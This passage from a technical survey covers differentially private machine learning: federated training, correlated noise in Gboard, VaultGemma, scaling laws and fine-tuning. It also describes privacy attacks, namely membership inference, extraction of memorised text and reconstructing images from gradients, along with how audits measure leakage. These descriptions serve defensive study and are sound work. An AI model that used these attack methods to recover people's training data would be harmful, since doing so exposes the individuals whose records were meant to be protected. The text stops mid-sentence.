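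Protecting the clients from the server as well multiplies the privacy part of the squared error by the number of clients, which is consistent with the 10,000-fold gap in variance above. Averaging the clients' separately trained models just once is nearly optimal when the number of clients is at most about the square root of the number of examples. For a million examples, that is about 1,000 clients, ignoring constants and the number of parameters. Adding one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss, raises this limit to about 10,000 clients.

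Tests with neural networks show a similar limit. *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (2025) compares runs of 25, 50 and 100 rounds on small images and finds that more rounds do not always raise accuracy, because each round gets less of the privacy budget. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) suggests giving early rounds more of the budget, when gradients tend to be larger.

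Researchers give different advice on how much local training clients should do. *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* (2025) concludes that clients should make only one pass over their data per round if the total number of gradient steps is fixed. *Balancing Privacy and Performance for Private Federated Learning Algorithms* (2023) derives a best number of local steps that depends on the privacy level and the clipping threshold. The best choice depends partly on where noise is added. If a client adds noise to every local gradient, each local step uses up privacy budget, just as a round does, and also causes drift. If noise is added only once per round, to the whole update, extra local steps don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

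### Noise that cancels across rounds

Sampling clients at random reduces the noise that privacy requires, as random batches do in DP-SGD, but only if an observer can't tell who took part. Servers often can't sample phones at random. At Google, phones join training only when they are charging, are connected to Wi-Fi and have enough battery, so the available phones change with the time of day.

Without random sampling, the server can still lower the total noise by making the noise in different rounds partly cancel. With a fixed server step size, the model after t rounds is the starting model plus a multiple of the sum of all updates, so its error depends on the noise in that sum rather than the noise in each round. Peter Kairouz and colleagues used this idea in 2021 in a method called DP-FTRL, where FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader".

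Take two rounds in which each user takes part only once and can change a sum by at most 1. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent normal draws with variance 1. The usual method adds z₁ in round 1 and z₂ in round 2, so the noise in the final total has variance 2. Now suppose that the server adds these instead:

Round 1: 1.25·z₁
Round 2: z₂ − 0.75·z₁

The final total contains 0.5·z₁ + z₂, which has a variance of only 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The tradeoff is a noisier model after round 1, with a variance of about 1.56 instead of 1.

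The privacy guarantee is unchanged. If u₁ and u₂ are the true sums in the two rounds, an observer can combine the two releases into

0.8·u₁ + z₁ and 0.6·u₁ + u₂ + z₂

This loses no information, because the observer could recover both releases from these two numbers. A user in round 1 shifts them by 0.8 and 0.6, a total distance of √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. A user in round 2 shifts only the second number, by 1. With independent noise, the shift would be 1 for a user in either round.

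However, the benefit depends on how often users take part. A user who contributes 1 in both rounds shifts the two numbers by 0.8 and 1.6, a distance of 1.79, compared with 1.41 under independent noise. Scaling the noise to match these distances gives the final total a variance of 4 under both methods, so the advantage disappears. In longer runs, correlated noise works best when each user takes part rarely and at widely spaced times.

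The general method is called matrix factorisation. Let G be the list of updates in all rounds, and let A be the matrix that turns it into running totals, with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above. The designer splits A into a product B·M and releases

B(MG + Z) = AG + BZ

where Z is independent noise. The columns of M determine how much noise privacy requires, and the rows of B determine how much of it reaches each running total. In the two-round example, M has the rows (0.8, 0) and (0.6, 1), and B has the rows (1.25, 0) and (0.5, 1).

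The gain grows with the number of rounds. If each user takes part once, the final total after 1,000 rounds of independent noise has a variance of 1,000. The original version of DP-FTRL arranges the rounds in a binary tree and draws noise for each branch. Each update enters about ten branches, and any running total includes noise from at most ten, so the variance is at most about 100. Using the matrix square root of A for both B and M lowers the variance to about 11. These comparisons assume no random sampling, which would reduce the noise the independent method needs.

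### Deployment in Gboard

Google uses correlated noise in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones, to train the models that predict and correct words. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report more than twenty such models in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, all pretrained on public data. By then, every neural model for next-word prediction in Gboard had a DP guarantee, and Google required one for any neural language model it launched there in future. Two of the models also used secure aggregation.

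The guarantees use a measure called zero-concentrated DP, with a single number ρ. For Gaussian noise, ρ is the mean of the privacy loss, which is 1/(2σ²) for one release. It implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ))

The published values of ρ ranged from 0.2 to 2. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these correspond to values of ε from about 4.5 to 15.6. The privacy guarantee covers everything that one device contributes.

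In this system, phones computed the updates themselves. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Japanese model used data from only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices over 38 days, and that most of the others never received a task.

Google has since moved the training to its own servers. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it once. Only programs that Google has listed in a public log can decrypt the data. These programs run inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the server's operator should not be able to read. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested that such hardware might play a larger role.

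The program inside the protected hardware takes the place of the trusted server, so it can add the noise once to the sum. Outsiders can check its code, and therefore its privacy guarantee. But the protection depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have security limitations. The raw data also leave the phone, though encrypted, and federated learning was originally meant to keep them there.

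Collecting the data first lets the program space out each device's contributions. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 devices per round, it can run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any device's data. The table compares the two systems after 5,000 rounds of training an English model.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds with the same device | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
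| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Google then tested an English model from the new system on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Its ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use, and typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Although ρ fell by a factor of three, ε fell by less, from about 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

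Hiding which encrypted uploads each round uses could lower ρ further without changing the noise. The operator can still see this information, so the privacy analysis can't rely on random sampling. So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, which are tiny compared with today's language models.

### Privacy noise and malicious clients

Some clients, called Byzantine, may try to sabotage training by sending false updates. One enormous update can dominate a plain average. With clipping, 100 malicious clients among 10,000 can move the average by at most 0.01·C in a round, but they can still push in the same direction every round.

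Robust aggregation rules try to identify or outvote such updates. They typically need the honest updates to resemble one another. One common form of this condition is

√(E‖g − E[g]‖²) ≤ κ·‖E[g]‖

where g is an honest client's gradient estimate and κ depends on the rule and the share of malicious clients. The noise must therefore be small compared with the average gradient, which is much stricter than the variance bound in convergence proofs, especially near a solution, where the average gradient approaches zero.

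*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) showed that privacy noise can break the condition when each client adds its own noise because it does not trust the server. Suppose that, before noise is added, the honest updates have an average of length 1 and typically differ from it by 0.5. A malicious client sends a vector of length 5 in the opposite direction. Any two honest updates are about 0.7 apart, while the malicious one is about 6 away from each honest one. Krum, a well-known robust rule, selects the update closest to its neighbours, so it avoids the malicious one.

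If each honest client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a million parameters, each noise vector has a length of about 10, so the honest updates are about 14 apart. The malicious update contains no noise and is only about 12 away from each of them, so Krum would now select it.

Larger local batches reduce the noise if the privacy guarantee covers single records. With b records per batch, the noise on a client's average gradient has a length of about σC√d/b. For σ = 10, C = 1 and a million parameters, a batch of 10,000 records reduces this length to 1. With 100 million parameters, the same reduction requires 100,000 records, which few clients have. If the guarantee covers a client's entire data, a larger batch does not help, because the client must hide its whole update.

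A later paper, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), replaces the strict condition with a weaker one that still gives an approximate convergence guarantee. It finds that carefully retuning the training settings can restore reasonable accuracy with both protections in place.

Moving the noise to the sum only partly avoids the conflict. Under secure aggregation, the server never sees individual updates, so it cannot compare them. A trusted server, or a program in protected hardware, could apply the robust rule and then add the noise, but it would have to calibrate the noise to the rule's sensitivity, which can be larger than that of a plain average. With Krum, for example, one client can change which update the rule selects, so the result can move by up to 2C, however many clients take part.

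## How much does private training cost, and what lowers the cost?

The error floors described so far are worst-case bounds with unknown constants, so they don't predict how good a particular private model will be. Researchers have to find that out by training models with different amounts of noise and comparing them. For language models, the main evidence comes from a study by Google researchers, which the company used to plan VaultGemma's training.

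### Measuring the effect of noise

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of computation used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted such laws to private training. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) in sequences of 512 tokens. Each run used DP-Adam with batches of 1,024 sequences and lasted up to 128,000 steps. They tested 18 levels of privacy noise and a baseline without noise.

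They set the noise through the noise-batch ratio (the noise multiplier divided by the batch size) because it measures the noise in the averaged gradient that updates the parameters. ε predicts the loss less well because the noise needed for a given ε also depends on how many people contributed data. Under Abadi and colleagues' formula, a team with a tenth of the data needs ten times as much noise for the same ε and number of steps, so its model will learn less.

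Using the noise-batch ratio also saved a lot of training. McKenna and colleagues first measured how the loss depends on model size, number of steps and the ratio. They could then use a privacy accountant to calculate the ratio for any ε, batch size and amount of data, and estimate the loss by interpolating between their measurements, without training another model.

The loss can vary with batch size even when the ratio is the same. In one test with a ratio of about 0.00003, the loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 3.97 with batches of 512. McKenna and colleagues had expected larger batches to do at least as well, and they found no explanation for the difference. The loss changed little for batches above 512, and private training normally uses batches far larger than that.

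Another limitation is that their runs made slightly less than one pass over the data, while many of the settings they recommend require hundreds of passes. The predictions therefore assume that each person can supply new text every time, so they may be too optimistic for small data sets.

### One configuration in numbers

Suppose ten million people each contribute one sequence, and the privacy guarantee is ε = 4 with δ = 10⁻⁸. In the study, the lowest predicted loss for this case is 2.81, from a model with 49 million parameters trained for 11,000 steps with batches of 220,000 sequences. A loss of 2.81 means the model typically gives the correct hidden token a probability of e^(−2.81), or about 6 percent.

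Training processes 11,000 × 220,000 × 512 tokens, or about 1.2 trillion. Each person's sequence enters about 240 batches. The usual estimate of the computation is six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, which gives

6 × 49 million × 1.2 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about 25,000 tokens per parameter. A common rule for training without privacy is to use 20. Under that rule, the same computation could train a model with about 1.8 billion parameters, 36 times as many.

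The huge batches are necessary because of the noise. This table shows roughly what happens if only the batch size changes:

| Batch size | Noise multiplier σ | Noise-batch ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 0.55 | 0.00025 |
| 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.000034 |
| 220,000 | 3.3 | 0.000015 |
| 2,200,000 | 32 | 0.000015 |

With small batches, σ has to stay above about 0.5, for the same reason as in VaultGemma's training. In this range, a batch ten times larger needs only a slightly larger σ, so the noise in the average gradient falls almost tenfold. Once σ is well above 1, it has to grow in proportion to the batch size, and the noise in the average gradient stops falling.

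McKenna and colleagues cite a rule that places the turning point near a batch size of n·√(ε/T), where n is the number of people and T is the number of steps. In this example, that is about 190,000, close to the batch size they recommend. Increasing the batch size from 220,000 to 2.2 million would take ten times as much computation per step and barely reduce the noise.

Batch size can also affect privacy when ε and δ stay the same, because a single pair (ε, δ) does not fully describe a guarantee. For ε = 8, McKenna and colleagues calculated how well an observer could guess whether a given sequence was in the data. The result varied greatly with batch size, even between settings with almost the same loss. They recommend reporting this difference along with ε and δ.

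### Smaller models, longer training

For the same amount of computation, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² operations, the best private models have about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Large batches use computation that could otherwise go into a larger model.

The noise also harms large models more. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) compares the gradient and noise parts of a private update to one layer of a network. Clipping keeps the gradient part at a fixed size, but the noise's largest possible effect on the layer's output grows with the square root of the layer's width. Quadrupling the width therefore doubles this effect relative to the gradient part.

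Their result also lets a trainer tune with less compute, by searching for the best learning rate on a narrow model and then rescaling it for the full model. The narrow model needs extra noise to imitate the full one, roughly twice as much if it is four times narrower. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2, learning rates found this way worked at least as well as rates tuned separately for each model.

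Choosing the wrong model size or batch size can waste most of the computation. McKenna and colleagues compared their best settings with three plausible alternatives for ten million people, each using 10¹⁹ operations:

| Model | Parameters | Steps | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertLarge | 335 million | 7,500 | 1,295 |
| BertMedium | 41 million | 5,000 | 15,879 |
| BertTiny | 4.5 million | 2,500 | 283,061 |

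The first is close to what following the rules for non-private training would give, while an expert who knows that privacy requires large batches might choose the last. For reasonable values of ε, the best settings matched the best of these three with a fifth of the computation. They used less than a hundredth of the computation that BertLarge did.

Even at ε = 1,000, a guarantee too weak to offer meaningful protection, the best number of tokens per parameter was closer to its value at ε = 1 than to its value without noise.

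### When extra computation stops helping

More computation lowers the loss only up to a point that depends on ε and the amount of data. For several cases, the table lists the best predicted loss and the amount of computation beyond which the loss hardly improves.

| People | ε | Loss | Parameters | Useful computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 5.89 | 4.6 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |
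| 1 million | 4 | 4.62 | 19 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 million | 64 | 2.82 | 49 million | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.73 | 17 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 million | 4 | 2.81 | 49 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 million | 64 | 1.66 | 330 million | 4.4 × 10²² |
| 100 million | 1 | 2.26 | 130 million | 5.2 × 10²¹ |
| 100 million | 4 | 1.66 | 330 million | 4.4 × 10²² |

With a million people and ε = 1, training even the smallest model in the study uses up the privacy budget before the model has learned much. A thousand times as much computation would help little, as the error floor predicts.

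More data lowers the loss substantially. At ε = 4, the loss falls from 4.62 with one million people to 2.81 with ten million and 1.66 with 100 million. Matching the effect of a tenfold increase in data without adding people requires raising ε from 4 to 64. ε must rise 16-fold rather than tenfold because the required noise falls more slowly than 1/ε when ε is large.

McKenna and colleagues suggest training a billion-parameter model on data from a billion people, with an ε of about 10 and roughly 10²³ operations. Few organisations have that much data or computing power.

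### VaultGemma

Google used these results to plan VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model it released in September 2025. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Before training it, the team refined the scaling laws by testing seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise-batch ratio. The final loss was within 1 percent of the team's prediction.

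Each batch held about 518,000 sequences. Each of the 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before every update, enough for 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences. Over 100,000 steps, training processed about 53 trillion tokens and took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters.

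McKenna and colleagues argue that clipping each sequence's gradient and adding noise take little computation compared with calculating the gradients, provided that the software can handle many separate gradients in parallel. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) describes the tools Google has published for this, which split very large batches into pieces that fit in memory and also support correlated noise.

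The report on *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores below are percentages, and the second column shows the score for random guessing.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (hard science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
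| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia without answer choices) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma barely beat guessing on the hard science questions. Its largest gap to Gemma 3 was on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of individual facts. This gap is expected because the privacy guarantee covers single sequences. The *VaultGemma* announcement explains that the model learns essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can learn facts that appear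 in many.

Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in more than privacy, so the table does not isolate the effect of the noise. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, added a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. They asked each model to write Wikipedia articles and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. For science topics, the share was 39.5 percent for VaultGemma and 50.3 percent for Gemma 2.

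GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent on the same topics, although it could not have trained on these articles, which all date from after 2020. VaultGemma probably did train on them. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored much higher than GPT-2, at 43.2 percent against 27.7.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how often a fact must recur before a model learns it. They trained the smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, 900 times in total.

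The problem is probably smaller for large data sets than this threshold suggests. Only 580 examples in each pass contained the invented facts, so at ε = 13 the noise-batch ratio would have been at least 0.001 even if every batch had included all 580. That is about 1,000 times the ratio in VaultGemma's training.

Google called VaultGemma the largest open language model pretrained with DP at the time of its release, on the model's information page. Researchers were still using it as their privately pretrained model in late 2026, which suggests that no larger open one had replaced it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026), for example, uses it.

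### Pretraining on public data

Most developers avoid private pretraining by starting from a model already trained on public data without noise and using DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the sensitive data. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes fine-tuning Mellum, a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters, on a company's internal code. Mellum had already learned to program from public code, so it needed the private data only to learn what was particular to the company.

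Pretraining can make private models much more accurate. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, where a model must sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The best model trained privately from scratch was about 39 percent accurate at ε = 8. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8 percent after private fine-tuning with a much stronger guarantee of ε = 1, about the same accuracy as the best non-private model trained only on ImageNet.

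The convergence bound for DP-SGD helps explain the improvement. Its error floor for the squared gradient is proportional to √Δ, where Δ is how far the loss can fall from its starting value. If pretraining reduces Δ to a hundredth of its original value, the floor drops to a tenth for the same ε and amount of private data. Training on the private data may also need to change a pretrained model in fewer directions.

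But pretraining helps less when the private data differ from the public data, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that common tests hide this. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10. ImageNet contains every category in CIFAR-10, so the model has learned what a cat looks like before private training begins. Medical records or private messages may have no close public equivalent. Without further training, one image model pretrained on web data was only 59.6 percent accurate on a medical test, slightly better than guessing.

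Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern for text. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and again measured the share of supported claims.

| Training | Science topics | AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 32.9% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 56.1% | 37.7% |

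GPT-J's pretraining data end in 2020, so they covered many of the science concepts but few of the AI products. At ε = 8, private fine-tuning kept about a third of the improvement on science topics and none on AI topics. The differences are small, and a language model did the scoring. Human reviewers who checked a sample of AI articles also found more unsupported claims after private training, even at ε = 16.

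Similarity between the public pretraining data and the private data makes pretraining useful, but it can also make attacks more successful. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that private fine-tuning data were generally easier to detect at the same ε when they resembled the pretraining data.

### Training fewer parameters

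DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter it trains, so training fewer parameters reduces the total noise. The most common way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the model's large weight matrices and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while thin matrices of 2,048 × 16 and 16 × 2,048 have 65,536 in total.

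Marek and colleagues trained a billion parameters when they fully fine-tuned the language model Pythia 1B, and a million when they used LoRA. *DP-SAPF* (2026) proves that the formal privacy guarantee is the same in both cases if the clipping threshold, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps are the same. The noise on each parameter is also the same, but LoRA trains a thousandth as many parameters, so the total variance of the noise is a thousand times smaller and the noise vector is about 32 times shorter.

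This does not make the model 32 times better, because LoRA also restricts how the model can change, and noise in directions where the loss is flat did little harm anyway. According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), LoRA improves on full private fine-tuning, but earlier studies still found scores several points below those of non-private training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

*Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) shows that the number of parameters is not all that matters. It compares LoRA with TTLoRA, which builds the update from a chain of even smaller arrays and trains only about 66,000 parameters. On a standard collection of text called PTB, with ε = 5, the results were:

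| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 53.8 |
| TTLoRA | 48.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.8 |

TTLoRA reached a lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) than LoRA while training fewer parameters. Full fine-tuning reached the lowest perplexity, even though it added noise to every parameter in the model. Training fewer parameters saves memory, but whether it improves accuracy depends on the method and the data.

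### What a fine-tuning guarantee leaves out

If a developer uses DP only for fine-tuning, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the pretraining data get "absolutely no privacy". The model may have memorised a phone number from a web page during pretraining, and fine-tuning with noise does not reliably remove it.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that data on the web can still be sensitive. A researcher may publish a phone number so that readers can ask about a paper, without expecting a language model to repeat it to strangers. Other people may upload private information by mistake or without permission. If a supposedly private model then reveals it, the developer can only reply that the privacy guarantee didn't cover that information. They fear that such cases would damage public trust in DP.

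A larger pretrained model can improve accuracy at a given ε while making the whole service less private. If the model is too big to run on a phone, users have to send their messages to a company's servers, and DP training does not hide those messages from the company.

Developers could instead pretrain on carefully selected sources, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether such data would be as useful, because much of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from huge, loosely filtered collections.

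Private pretraining avoids the choice between the two, and the VaultGemma team gives this as a main reason for its work. Google recommends the model as a base for fine-tuning on sensitive data, such as medical or financial records. If the fine-tuning is also private, with ε = 5, a person with one sequence in each data set has a total ε of at most 7. The guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because the team reused one that Google had built without DP.

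Private pretraining gives developers a much weaker model to fine-tune. VaultGemma scores 11 percent on TriviaQA, while a model of the same size pretrained without privacy protection can score almost 40 percent.

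## What does the noise protect against in practice?

In return for lost accuracy, privacy noise limits what an attacker can learn about the training data. Researchers mostly test it against three attacks.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV. A simple method is to measure the model's loss on the record, because models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on.

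An extraction attack gets a language model to reproduce memorised text, usually by giving it the beginning of a passage. Releasing only text that the model generates is safer than releasing the model itself, but it does not rule out extraction. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model without noise on emails that included planted texts, in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They then trained a second model on 100,000 emails generated by the first, and the second model could still complete some of the planted texts.

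In gradient reconstruction, the attacker sees the updates that participants send in federated learning and works backwards to the images or text behind them.

### What ε allows an attacker to do

A membership test has a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags, and a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it correctly flags. The earlier limit on an observer's two error rates, rewritten in these terms, is

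TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ

With a false positive rate of 1 percent and a negligible δ, the test can identify at most 2.7 percent of members at ε = 1 and 7.4 percent at ε = 2. At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981 percent, which sets no limit because it exceeds 100 percent. A second limit comes from applying the definition of DP to the event that the test does not flag the record, but at ε = 8 that limit is 99.97 percent.

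These limits hold for every algorithm with the given ε and δ. Gaussian noise leaks less than the worst such algorithm, as the last column shows for a single noisy release with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, any algorithm | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 25% |

A single pair (ε, δ) therefore leaves out a lot about how much a training run can leak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing the whole trade-off between the two error rates or, for Gaussian noise, the one number that describes it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) adds that runs with the same ε and δ but different batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps can leak very different amounts.

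DP limits extraction in a similar way. Suppose one training record contains a random number that an outsider would guess with probability p. With access to the model, the outsider can guess it with probability at most e^ε·p + δ. At ε = 8, the limit for a four-digit PIN rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 30 percent. For a random 16-digit number, e^ε·p is still only about 3 in 10 trillion, so the limit is practically δ. A guarantee too weak to hide membership can therefore still protect a long secret if the secret appears in only one privacy unit.

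### Measuring the leakage

A privacy audit uses these inequalities in reverse. The auditor plants an unusual example, called a canary, in the training data, trains many models with and without it, and tests how well an attack can tell the two groups apart. Liang and colleagues convert the error rates into an estimate of ε:

ε̂ = max{ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)}

FNR is the false-negative rate, or 1 − TPR. If the measured rates are accurate, an attack with a TPR of 20 percent and an FPR of 1 percent shows that the true ε is at least ln(0.2/0.01), or about 3.0. Audits can therefore expose mistakes in software that is supposed to be private. Annamalai and colleagues report that researchers have found such bugs in implementations of DP-SGD.

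In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) audited small image classifiers trained with a stated ε of 10. For each audit, they trained 400 models, half of them with the canary, and gave the attacker only the final model. The table shows their estimates of ε for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
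| A training image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |
| An image altered until the model misclassifies it | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| An image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 3.46 |

The gap can be even larger for language models. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an estimate of 0.086 for Pythia 1B at a stated ε of 5, averaged over four random seeds.

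Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so some auditors create many canaries (test examples) for a single run and guess which ones the trainer included. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the best audit of this kind for DP-SGD estimated ε at about 4.5 when the stated ε was 8, even though the auditor could see every intermediate model and choose the canaries' gradients.

### Is the bound pessimistic, or are the attacks weak?

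Part of the gap is statistical. With 200 models in each group, even an attack that made no mistakes could establish an ε of only about 4.2. The true FPR could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, because an attack with that rate has a 5 percent chance of producing no false positives in 200 trials. Establishing an ε of 10 would take about 66,000 models without the canary. Modi and colleagues avoid training that many by assuming that the error rates follow the curve for Gaussian noise. They warn that such shortcuts can inflate the estimate, so excessive caution does not explain the low values in their table.

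The stated ε may be too pessimistic for real attackers, most of whom have only the finished model. Liang and colleagues found some support for this in experiments where they kept the parameters in a bounded region. Their estimate of ε levelled off as training continued, as their theory predicts.

On the other reading, the attacks are not good enough yet. An audit gives a lower limit on the true ε, and a better attack can raise that limit. This happened to HAMP, a defence that disguises how confident a model is in its answers. A later attack ignored the confidence scores and recorded only whether the model gave the right label for each of 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image. When Modi and colleagues repeated this attack, it identified 28.5 percent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, which corresponds to an ε of at least 5.6.

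Stronger attackers do get close to the bound. Modi and colleagues cite several audits of DP-SGD that came within about 30 percent of the stated ε, first with attackers who could choose gradients and see every update, and later with attackers who saw only the final model. But Annamalai and colleagues count only one final-model audit as tight when the attacker can only add an example to the data, and that audit covered logistic regression rather than neural networks.

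The bound is therefore close to accurate for the observer it assumes, but we don't know how much it overstates the risk from someone who downloads a neural network.

Modi and colleagues also showed how easily an audit can give a low result. During DP-SGD, they repeatedly removed the examples with the largest gradients, up to about 10 percent of the training data in total. They proved that this does not change the stated ε of 10. In the six audits above, the estimates fell to between 0 and 0.69, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Either the filtered training is far more private than the theory guarantees, or the filter just removes the canaries that current audits rely on. With canaries designed to evade the filter, they still measured less leakage than without the filter, but they acknowledge that the results can't settle which explanation is right.

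### Reconstructing data from gradients

An attacker can recover a record from the gradient of a linear model up to a common factor, and in many neural networks can find that factor too. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has one weight per input and a bias, which is a number added to the weighted sum. For a single example, the gradient for the weights is the input multiplied by a factor, and the gradient for the bias is that factor. If the input is (3, 5) and the factor is 0.2, the participant sends (0.6, 1) and 0.2, and the attacker divides the first by the second to recover (3, 5).

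With a larger batch, the division gives a mixture of the inputs. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) points out that the weights of this mixture always add up to 1. If the batch also contains the input (1, 2), and the two inputs have the multipliers 0.3 and 0.1, the division gives (2.5, 4.25), which is three quarters of the first input plus one quarter of the second. Every neuron gives a different mixture, so the mixtures from a layer with more active neurons than inputs narrow down where the inputs can lie.

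The attacker then starts from random images and adjusts them until the gradient they produce matches the real one. Bouros and Liavas measured the results with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, where 0 means identical. For CIFAR-10 and a small network, the attack's best score was 0.08 with 16 images in a batch, 0.47 with 128 and 0.58 with 256. But a large batch is not a reliable defence. On the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet, with a network in which every neuron stayed active, the best score for a batch of 128 was still 0.09.

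Noise makes reconstruction much harder than membership inference, because an attacker needs far more information to rebuild an image than to recognise one. In the earlier example with a million parameters, the noise vector was ten times as long as the gradient, but very little of it lay along the gradient. An attacker who already has the record can compute its gradient and measure only the component in that direction, where the gradient is 100 times as large as the noise. Reconstructing the record is harder because the attacker has to recover all the coordinates, and the noise affects every one of them.

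This advantage shrinks if the attacker knows what the data should look like. If that knowledge narrows the gradient down to 100 directions, the noise in those directions is only a tenth as long as the gradient. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*. They used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to reconstruct images from noisy gradients better than earlier attacks could, without knowing what kind of images the participants held.

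Experiments also show a threshold below which the noise does little:

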